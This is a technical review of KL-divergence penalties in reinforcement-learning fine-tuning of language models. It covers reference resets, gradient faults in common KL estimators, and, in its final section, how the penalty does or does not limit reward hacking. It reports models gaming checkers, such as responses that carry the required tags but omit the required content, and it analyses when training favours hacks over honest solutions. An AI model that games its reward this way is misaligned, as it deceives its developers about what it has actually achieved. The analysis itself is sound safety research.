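Removing even a very small penalty can apparently make a run fail. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed when β was zero, as a plot of the format reward shows, but a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score on a benchmark of such questions rose from 23.3 to 35.4, slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0.

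Liao and colleagues suggest that the collapse may be specific to this kind of problem. They plot only one curve for each setting, so chance may have played a part. They also trained LoRA adapters at a fairly high learning rate, and a lower one might also have prevented the collapse. They kept the reference fixed throughout, so the result supports a small penalty but isn't evidence for or against updating the reference.

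In this study, the format reward saturated at 1 early in training, while accuracy rose slowly. The small penalty evidently did not pull the model away from the format it had learned. It also did not prevent reward hacking. Some responses had the required tags but left out the observation the model was supposed to write.

### Replacing the reference on a schedule

DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 training steps instead of waiting for problems to arise. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, enough for 25 replacements before the end of the run. DeepSeek made 16 updates on the responses from each round of sampling, so each reference lasted for 25 rounds.

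R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so frequently replacing the reference model is at least compatible with large gains. Showing that the replacements contributed would require a comparison with a fixed reference. One jump in accuracy clearly had another cause, since it came when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, halfway between two replacements.

A moving reference can also slow a change that the developers want. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) shortens a model's reasoning by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a number slightly below 1 for every reasoning token. With a factor of 0.9999, a correct response earns 0.980 if it uses 200 reasoning tokens and 0.970 if it uses 300.

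An all-correct group therefore still has a reward gradient, and the pressure toward shorter responses continues after accuracy has saturated. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They add a KL penalty toward a reference that they refresh periodically, which limits how fast the policy changes without tying it to its original response length. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 170 tokens per response with the discount and 218 without it, at the same accuracy of 91.1%. Both runs used the same update frequency and β, so the comparison measures the effect of the discount, not of the moving reference.

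### Resets compared with a weaker or declining β

A moving reference might be no more than a complicated way to weaken the penalty. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum before each reset. Each stage then applies the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ to the latest reference, so after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimum after k stages is also the optimum for a single stage with the first reference and a coefficient of β/k. For example, ten stages at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1. If the first reference solves a prompt 10% of the time, the success rate at β = 1 is 23% after one stage, 45% after two and 99.96% after ten.

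Ackermann and colleagues, who derive this equivalence, tested whether it holds in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and reset the reference every 200 steps. A learned reward model scored the summaries during training, and a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, compared the final summaries with reference summaries. These are the shares that the gold model preferred:

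| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

β was tuned separately for the two methods. For the smaller Pythia model, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so a moving reference does not require a tiny coefficient. None of the weaker penalties toward a fixed reference matched the results with resets.

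They also tried a declining schedule on this model. It kept the first reference and used a coefficient of β/i in the i-th period, which in every period gives the same theoretical optimum as the resets. The schedule clearly beat a constant β but did worse than the resets. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets do more than stop the KL term from dominating. Their explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to a region that training found in the previous stage, where the reward model is accurate, while a schedule still ties the policy to the first model.

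They found it important to continue each stage after the reward had stopped rising. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses during this time, and longer stages generally gave better results. A developer who resets as soon as progress stalls, as NVIDIA sometimes did, would miss this benefit.

However, the benefit depends on a reward that can be wrong. After 1,200 steps, the reward model gave similar scores to policies trained with and without resets, but the gold model scored the policy with resets clearly higher. An exact answer check leaves no such gap, so this experiment is weak evidence about resets with verifiable rewards. The results were mixed even with learned rewards. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a fixed reference did better than resets at 3 billion parameters (52.8% against 49.2%), and the two were nearly equal for the smaller models. Training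 without regularisation did worse than either method at all three sizes.

### An online refiner

Another alternative constrains the policy only when the reference model can improve on its response. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) give the reference model a prompt and the policy's response, and ask it to correct mistakes while changing as little as possible. If the corrected response earns a higher reward than the original, an extra training term makes the policy more likely to produce it.

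In the programming task, the refiner is instructed to copy a fully correct program unchanged. Even if it changes the program, the result cannot earn more than the full reward, so the constraint does not apply. The refiner therefore does not influence the policy once the reward has saturated, whereas a KL penalty in the loss still does. But the refiner also does not prevent drift that leaves the reward unchanged, such as a change in style among correct programs.

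Ma and colleagues first compared the refiner with two alternatives, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference and no constraint, using PPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On both dialogue and programming tasks, the reward levelled off with the KL penalty and eventually collapsed without a constraint, but kept rising with the refiner. They had raised the learning rate until the run with the KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted β until it was stable. The comparison therefore tests conditions that are hard for a fixed reference and may not be typical.

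They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs. Its average score on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with *DAPO* and 33.0% with the refiner added. Their settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the *DAPO* run, although the original *DAPO* recipe has no KL penalty, so part of the gap may come from that penalty. The refiner also supplies corrected programs to learn from, which could improve the model even without a stabilising effect. Training took 48% longer because of the extra responses.

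### What a moving reference gives up

Resetting the reference after saturation changes which behaviour the penalty preserves. A penalty toward a reference that solves a prompt 10% of the time favours a return to failure, whereas a penalty toward one that solves it 99% of the time opposes that return, even when there is no reward gradient. The penalty then helps to keep what the model has learned, along with everything else it has picked up during training.

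A moving reference sets no lasting limit on rewarded behaviour. Suppose the first reference gives the only rewarded response once in 1,000 attempts. With a fixed reference and a β of 0.5, the optimal policy gives that response 0.7% of the time. After four resets of the reference, it does so 96% of the time. NVIDIA's β of 0.0001 sets practically no such limit even before a reset, because a single stage already allows almost any rewarded response that the reference ever produces.

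For behaviour that the reward ignores, exact training would lose nothing, since every stage preserves the proportions among equally rewarded responses. Real training makes errors, and each reset makes the errors so far part of the new reference. Suppose the first model answers in the user's language 99% of the time, and side effects of training halve the odds of this in every stage:

| After stage | Answers in the user's language | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the first reference (nats) |
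|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 75.6% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.02 | 3.90 |

The divergence from the latest reference is at most 0.06 nats in every stage, so a log of the KL penalty would look normal. Yet by the tenth stage the model has almost completely lost the habit. R1-Zero's reference changed more often than this. Many of the side effects would cancel out if their directions varied from stage to stage, but the penalty doesn't ensure that they do.

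After enough resets, the penalty limits only how fast the policy changes. It can reverse accidental drift only as far back as the latest copy, and only until the next reset. Developers can still detect slow drift by saving the first model and measuring the policy's KL divergence from it at every reset. This adds little overhead because the first model does not have to stay in memory during training.

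## The case that the penalty adds noise or a wrong gradient

A KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference model only if its gradient pushes the policy toward that model. In several common implementations, the gradient doesn't do this, or does so only partly. One version adds random noise, and the version in GRPO penalises KL(reference, policy) instead of KL(policy, reference). These faults matter most after the reward saturates, when there may be little reward gradient to outweigh them.

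### Three estimates of the divergence

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy sampled. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, described three formulas for this in a 2020 blog post. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The formulas are

$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u.$$

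In the earlier example, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%, while the reference gives each 50%. The true divergence is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A | Value if B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the right value, but k2 is biased. Developers like k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1 when the two models are close. But k3 can also vary far more than k1. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve to estimate its divergence from a wide one. In four repeats, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27.

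### Why a good estimate can have a bad gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator that gets the value right can still get the gradient wrong. When the weights change, the average of an estimator $k$ changes for two reasons. The estimate for each response changes, and so does the probability of sampling that response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta].$$

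*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows how common code omits one of the gradient's two parts. If the estimator is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only the first part. If the estimator is in the reward, training computes only the second. A correct gradient needs both parts unless one is zero.

For one token, the gradient of KL(policy, reference) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Each estimator in the loss replaces the logarithm with a multiplier of its own:

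- **k1** has a multiplier of 1. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The expected gradient is therefore zero, and the reference model has dropped out of it.
- **k2** has the multiplier $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is correct, even though k2 gets the value wrong.
- **k3** has the multiplier $1-u$. The 1 averages to zero as before, and the rest averages to $-\sum \pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the gradient of KL(reference, policy).

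Researchers usually call KL(policy, reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference, policy) the forward KL. GRPO puts the k3 estimator in the loss, so at each token it penalises the forward KL.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect of k3 "completely incidental". The term $u-1$ averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise in the estimate. Multiplying it by any constant λ leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ. With λ = 0.5, the logged divergence would be the same on average, but the penalty would be half as strong.

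### k1 in the loss as a random walk

With k1 in the loss, as in Raschka's code, the penalty makes the sampled tokens slightly less likely at each step. It multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by 1, even when the policy and the reference are identical, so the noise persists. With k2, the multiplier is zero for any token to which both models assign the same probability.

While the reward still varies, this noise may be small compared with the reward gradient. After saturation, if every answer in a batch is correct, the reward gradient is zero and only the noise remains. A small β would keep the steps small under plain gradient descent, but Adam would scale a long series of small gradients up to full-sized steps. The weights would then take a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, a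 weight would typically be about 100 full-sized steps from where it began.

Reusing a batch makes this worse. The expected gradient of k1 is zero only while the policy matches the model that produced the batch. After the first update, minimising k1 on the same responses pushes the policy further from that model.

The experiments fit this account. Tang and Munos applied only the penalty to a small table of probabilities that started far from its target. With k1 in the loss, the divergence grew. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, with five responses per prompt and β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the loss performed about as well as without a penalty, but training became unstable at higher values. Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β.

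In Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiment, the run with k1 in the loss at first closely followed the run without a penalty. Later, its policy suddenly moved further from the reference model than the policy trained without a penalty. The final rewards were similar, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed this change.

### Two tokens under k3

The forward and reverse KL are nearly the same when the policy is close to the reference, but very different when it isn't. The table compares a token that the policy has newly adopted with one that it has nearly dropped. A positive multiplier lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

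| Penalty | Policy 0.9, reference 0.001 | Policy 0.01, reference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k2 in the loss (reverse KL) | 6.8 | −3.9 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 1.0 | −49 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in the reward | 5.8 | 45 |

For the adopted token, k3's multiplier cannot exceed 1. If the reference gave the token a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL's multiplier would rise to 13.7, while k3's would stay at 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 is a weaker constraint late in training, when the policy gives the tokens it usually picks a much higher probability than the reference does.

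This is right for a typical sample but incomplete, because the multiplier on the sampled token isn't the whole force. Suppose the policy chooses between a new token, which the reference picks 0.1% of the time, and everything else. The following numbers give the average amount by which a gradient step lowers the log-odds of the new token, in units of β times the learning rate:

| Policy's probability for the new token | Reverse KL | k3 in the loss |
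|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.99 |

While the policy is still adopting the new token, k3 resists only about a quarter as strongly as the reverse KL. Once the token is dominant, k3 resists more strongly on average. But when the token's probability is 99%, almost all of that resistance comes from the 1% of samples in which the policy picks something else. In the other 99%, k3's resistance is about one seventh of the reverse KL's. In practice, then, k3 usually does little against new behaviour and occasionally makes a large correction, which training code commonly shrinks by capping the size of the whole gradient.

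The last row of the two-token table shows a different failure. With k3 in the reward, both multipliers are positive, so the penalty pushes down even the token that the policy already uses too rarely. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that the expected gradient of this placement is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The penalty therefore partly rewards moving away from the reference. In the paper's experiments, training collapsed completely or partially at every β for both models.

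### How k3 changes the balance after saturation

Because k3 penalises a different divergence, it also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy for a reward minus β times the forward KL as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant λ, unrelated to the one above, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like the exponential formula for the reverse KL, this keeps the reference's proportions among responses with equal reward. But it is much less willing to give up failures. The forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops something that the reference does, so some failures always remain. For a prompt that the reference solves 10% of the time, the failure rates at the optimum are:

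| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 8.9% |
| 0.04 | 1 in 8 billion | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | practically none | 0.09% |

For small β, the failure rate under the forward KL is roughly β times the reference's own failure rate. The formula is exact when a single token decides the choice. A long response usually spreads the change over many tokens, with probability ratios closer to 1, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in a real run.

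With k3, the penalty can outweigh the correction from a sampled failure. Suppose one token decides whether an answer is right, and the reference picks the wrong token 90% of the time while the policy picks it 1% of the time. In a group of eight with one failure, the wrong token has an advantage of −2.65. The k3 multiplier on it is 1 − 90 = −89, so at β = 0.04 the penalty pushes its probability up with a strength of 3.56, which exceeds the downward push from the advantage and makes the error more likely. With k2, the upward push would be only 0.18.

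Under k3, the task reward and the KL penalty balance when the policy fails about 1.4% of the time. At β = 0.001, they balance when it fails about once in 3,000 attempts, a rate few developers would notice.

An accurate penalty gradient produces only a shallow decline in accuracy after saturation. A visible decline therefore requires an additional cause, and k3 is a candidate. In the Hugging Face forum case, a format reward stalled at 0.96. For the reward and the penalty to balance at that level, β would have to be 0.2 to 0.3 under the reverse KL. If the run used k3, a β of about 0.08 would be enough, though even that is twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

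The choice of estimator also affects the diagnosis of why NVIDIA's prolonged training stalled. The earlier estimate assumed k3, under which a token could match the smallest reward signal at a probability ratio of about 2,600. But Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's ProRL, a closely related project, used k2 in the loss. If the later runs did too, a single token would need a log-ratio of about 2,600 nats to match that signal, which is far too large to occur. The penalty could then have stalled the run only through a small, steady pull.

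### Samples from an older policy

All the gradients above assume on-policy training. GRPO often makes several updates on one batch, and by the second update the responses come from an older policy. If a token had a probability of 10% when the batch was sampled and has 20% now, it appears in the batch half as often as it would under the current policy.

The reward term corrects for sampling from an older policy by multiplying by the importance ratio $w$, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. Common implementations leave this ratio out of the KL term. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's gradient is therefore a biased estimate for the off-policy objective it is meant to optimise.

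How the code applies the missing ratio matters a great deal. If the code treats $w$ as a constant, it corrects for the age of the samples, but k3 still penalises the forward KL. If the code differentiates through $w$ as well, the product rule adds a second term:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\,(k_3 + 1 - u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The $u$ and the 1 cancel, leaving the correct reverse-KL gradient for the token. This also works when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1, because the gradient of the ratio supplies the missing term. Differentiating through the ratio also corrects the gradient of k1. The gradient of k2 is already correct without the extra term, so with k2 the ratio has to be treated as a constant.

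*A Comedy of Estimators* credits Zhang and colleagues with finding that multiplying k1 or k3 by the ratio gives an unbiased gradient for each token. DeepSeek adopted this form of k3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, explaining that plain k3 gives a huge multiplier to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noisy updates can destabilise training. The second column of the two-token table shows this problem.

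Liu and colleagues recommend a more general procedure. The developer works out the chosen estimator's multiplier, then treats it like an advantage, applying the importance ratio and PPO's clipping to it. The KL term can use the same clipping rule as the reward term or a stricter one.

### What a token does to the rest of the response

A penalty that compares the two models one token at a time gives the wrong gradient for the whole response, even when its gradient for each token is correct. Choosing a token changes the text that follows, and so changes the divergence at later tokens. The penalty's gradient leaves out this effect.

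Suppose a solution can begin with algebra or with trial and error, and the policy and the reference both choose each opening half the time. They agree on every later token after algebra, but their divergence adds up to 3 nats after trial and error. Because they agree on the first token, a penalty in the loss has no effect on that token, whichever estimator is used. The gradient of the whole response's divergence would discourage trial and error because of the 3 nats that follow it.

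In the full gradient, the multiplier for a token is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Tang and Munos show that the log-ratios of earlier tokens can be left out because their contribution to the gradient averages to zero. This removes almost half the terms, but the sum over a response of 10,000 tokens is still very noisy. Subtracting the average total of the other responses to the same prompt reduces the noise without adding bias.

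In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient when the whole response is treated as a single action. When training applies k2 token by token, as is usual for language models, the gradient omits each token's effect on the KL penalty at later tokens, while k1 in the reward includes it. The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is also per token and has the same limitation.

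Another distortion, unique to k3, is that it resists a new multi-token behavior more strongly than an equally unlikely single-token one. Suppose the policy takes an action 72.9% of the time and the reference takes it 0.1% of the time. If the action is a single token, the reverse-KL multiplier is 6.6 and k3's is 1.0. If it takes three tokens, each with probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference, the reverse-KL multipliers still add up to 6.6, but k3's add up to 2.7. k3's resistance is therefore weakest against changes that can depend on a single token, such as switching language or deciding to stop reasoning.

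### Correct gradients compared with k3 in practice

Putting k3 in the loss was stable in the on-policy experiments of *A Comedy of Estimators*, despite its wrong gradient. Presumably this is because the forward KL still has its minimum at the reference model. Putting k1 in the reward was also stable and led to better scores. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, these were the average relative gains of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss:

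| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The science questions come from MMLU and were not part of the training. Qwen's larger gain on them suggests that an accurate penalty preserves abilities outside the training task, but Llama shows the opposite pattern.

The paper also tested putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient. With β = 0.1 and 150 steps, k3 in both places did best on the science questions, and k1 in the reward did best on mathematics. Every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss. The result for k3 in both places is good evidence that the gradient matters, since it differs from k3 in the loss only by the restored part.

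It is less clear why the scores differ. During training, k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as expected, while k1 in the reward led to lower entropy. According to the paper, neither observation explains the difference in scores. The comparison also holds β fixed, but the same β can produce a much stronger or weaker pull under different estimators. Performance fell as β rose, so some of the gap may come from penalty strength alone. Comparing the estimators at equal measured divergence would separate the effect of penalty strength from that of the estimator.

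Liu and colleagues obtained nearly the reverse result. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 mathematics problems using GRPO, with β = 0.5 and one update per batch. These are the average scores on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
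| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Here k2, which has the correct gradient for each token, scored slightly below k3 in every column, and both scored far below training without a penalty. Training with k2 was also steadier and kept the policy closer to the reference. The β was ten times the smallest value in the on-policy runs of *A Comedy of Estimators* and 500 times DeepSeek's, so the results mostly show the effect of a penalty that is far too strong. At that strength, a more accurate penalty limits the model's learning more.

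The general scores show how much the reference matters. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. It probably gave answers in a format that the grader couldn't parse. A penalty toward that model preserves this failure even if the penalty's gradient is correct.

### The reply that these are faults of implementation

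Defenders of the penalty can accept nearly all of this criticism. A coding error in the KL term is a reason to fix the code, and a developer can do that in a few lines by replacing k3 with k2 or multiplying k3 by the importance ratio. Tang and Munos also say explicitly that they are not judging whether language-model training needs KL regularisation.

Even a biased penalty can be useful. *A Comedy of Estimators* also trained models asynchronously, on responses from policies up to about ten updates old. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training was unstable without a penalty, but both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised it at β = 0.005, and k1 in the reward again scored higher. None of the gradients is exactly right when the samples are this old, so stability evidently doesn't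 require an exact gradient.

However, in ordinary GRPO, switching from k3 in the loss to the recommended k1 in the reward, with no other changes, would make the penalty much stronger after saturation than intended. The experiments that support the switch subtracted a baseline from the reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which cancels β in an all-correct group, as shown earlier.

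Liu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation, for example 0.1, to address a related problem. In the earlier example of eight correct responses with totals from 0.988 to 0.995, this would shrink the largest advantage from 1.53 to 0.035, and β would matter again. Not dividing by the standard deviation at all has a similar effect.

A correct estimator also doesn't remove sampling noise. Its expected gradient points toward the reference, but the gradient from a single batch can point elsewhere, especially if the log-ratios add up over thousands of tokens. Summing over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one would remove the noise at that step. Tang and Munos prefer this exact calculation when feasible, but Liu and colleagues consider it impractical for language models because it takes too much memory.

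Developers can test an implementation by setting the reward to zero and starting from a policy that differs from the reference. The divergence should fall steadily if the penalty works, but with k1 in the loss it will wander or grow. A short run is enough, and would have exposed the fault in Raschka's code before training with a reward.

The faults also weaken some of the evidence against the penalty. Tang and Munos name TRL and open-instruct among the libraries whose code may be affected, and the published pseudocode for GRPO has the same problem. A run that did better without a KL term may have done so only because the term was faulty. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the corrected version of k3 and still reports that mathematics training can do better with a weak penalty or none.

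## The safety case: limiting reward hacking

The main safety argument for pulling the policy toward the reference model is that it limits reward hacking. This argument works well for prompts that the reference model often solves honestly, but the pull can favour a hack on prompts that it almost never solves honestly.

### The penalised optimum as a Bayesian update

The penalty was originally meant to keep the policy producing responses that a learned reward scores reliably, and the same reason can apply to a checker. Developers usually write a checker while looking at responses from the reference model or a closely related one, so they have had little chance to notice the checker's mistakes on very different responses.

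Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under the penalised objective, the reward-tilted reference, is a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward. If people trust the prior and the evidence is sound, they have good reason to trust the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to an agent's whole trajectory, which covers tasks with many steps.

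On this reading, β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. With a 0/1 reward, passing the check multiplies a response's odds relative to a failing one by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by a 435-digit number at β = 0.001. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, likewise says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while the opposite extreme treats the observation as "absolute truth". A developer who sets β to 0.001 is therefore trusting the checker almost completely.

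At such a small β, only the prior's mix of passing responses survives. Developers can therefore check for hacks before training by sampling from the reference model, keeping the responses that pass the check, and reading them. If 300 randomly chosen passes include no hack, the true share of hacks is below 1% with about 95% confidence, and the same limit applies to the ideal penalised policy on those prompts. Without the penalty, an optimal policy could exceed this limit.

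Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned that unpenalised training collapses onto a few high-reward texts, which they treat as a separate problem from a wrong reward. They do not claim that the Bayesian reading solves reward hacking. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. A flawed reward gives a flawed posterior, however well training approximates it, and they say that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want.

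### What a limit on the divergence rules out

Suppose the reference model shows some unwanted behaviour with probability ε, and training keeps the KL divergence on a prompt below a budget of $K$ nats. The policy's probability of the behaviour, $q$, must then satisfy

$$q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon} \le K.$$

Responses can also differ in other ways, but such differences only use up more of the budget. For small ε, this gives a simpler approximate limit:

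$$q \lesssim \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

If the reference never shows the behaviour, no finite budget lets the policy show it. For behaviours that are merely rare, the limits are loose. Solving the exact inequality gives these maximum probabilities:

| Probability under the reference | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2.3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 43% | 100% |
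| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 20% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 13% | 52% |

A policy needs a KL budget of at least 2.3 nats to always solve a prompt that the reference solves 10% of the time. Even this minimum is enough to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of 20%. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the reference only lowers that limit to 13%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of ε, the behaviour's probability under the reference.

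These are worst cases, in which the policy uses its whole KL budget on the unwanted behaviour. If it uses all 2.3 nats to solve the prompt honestly, it has none left for that behaviour. But the budget usually applies to the average over many prompts, so the policy can concentrate the behaviour on some of them. For example, suppose the reference shows a behaviour one time in a million. If the policy always shows it on one prompt in six and matches the reference on the other five, the average KL is also 2.3 nats.

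Most recipes multiply the divergence by a fixed coefficient β and subtract the result from the reward, instead of capping the divergence directly. With a 0/1 reward, the penalty at the optimum cannot exceed the policy's gain in reward, which is at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/β. That is 25 nats at β = 0.04 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes only 13.8 nats. At the coefficients that reasoning recipes use, the limit on divergence alone therefore rules out almost nothing, and the safety case has to rest on competition between honest successes and hacks.

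### Honest success against a hack

The penalised optimum keeps the reference's proportions among responses with the same reward. If an honest solution and a hack both earn the full reward, their shares depend on how often the reference produces each:

| Honest success under the reference | Hack under the reference | Honest share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
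| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

The hack is equally rare in every row, but the prompts differ in difficulty, and on the hardest one the ideal penalised policy hacks 99% of the time. Auditing the reference's passes would reveal this, but it would take many attempts to collect them, since the reference passes that prompt only about once in 1,000 attempts.

After the reward saturates, the penalty can move these shares in either direction. Suppose a policy always passes and hacks half of the time. If the reference solves the prompt honestly 2% of the time, raising the policy's honest share to 95% reduces the divergence by 0.85 nats, so the penalty discourages the hack. If the reference solves it honestly only 0.001% of the time, lowering the honest share to 1% reduces the divergence by 1.62 nats, so the penalty discourages the honest solution. A penalty toward the old reference could therefore slowly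 bring the hack back after a developer has taught the model to solve hard problems honestly.

The penalty's pull also weakens as the hack becomes more common. For the prompt with 2% honest success, an exact penalty gradient lowers the log-odds of the hack by 0.75 per step, in units of β times the learning rate, when half of the successes are hacks. This falls to 0.075 when 99% are hacks and 0.001 when 99.99% are. So the penalty is much better at keeping a hack rare than at removing one that is already common. Resetting the reference at that point would make the problem worse, since the hack would then be part of the reference.

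A hack can also spread across prompts, which the optimum for a single prompt ignores. The same few tokens may pass the check on thousands of prompts, while every honest solution is different. Because all prompts share one set of weights, each rewarded hack makes the hack more likely on every prompt, and honest successes may not generalise as quickly. This strengthens the case for a KL penalty on prompts where honest solutions are common, because the penalty opposes the spread even when the reward does not. But a small β may be too weak to stop the spread while the reward still varies.

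### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

So far the reward has been 0 or 1, which limits how much reward a policy can gain from a single mistake. Many learned rewards have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward that is the sum of true usefulness and an error. In their setting, whether a small KL divergence guarantees a useful policy depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this happens more slowly than under any exponential decline.

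With heavy tails, a policy can copy the reference almost all the time and very occasionally produce a response with an enormous error. Suppose it produces errors above $t$ with probability $1/t$. These responses then add at least 1 to the average reward, whatever $t$ is. The next table gives the divergence this costs if errors above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference, a heavy tail, or $e^{-t}$, a light one:

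| Error above | Frequency in the policy | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to reach a given average reward falls toward zero, so even a strict limit on the divergence leaves the average reward unlimited. The resulting policy is almost identical to the reference model and, if true usefulness has a light tail, hardly more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They also prove that selecting responses with a very high reward fails in much the same way, so the problem isn't specific to the KL divergence.

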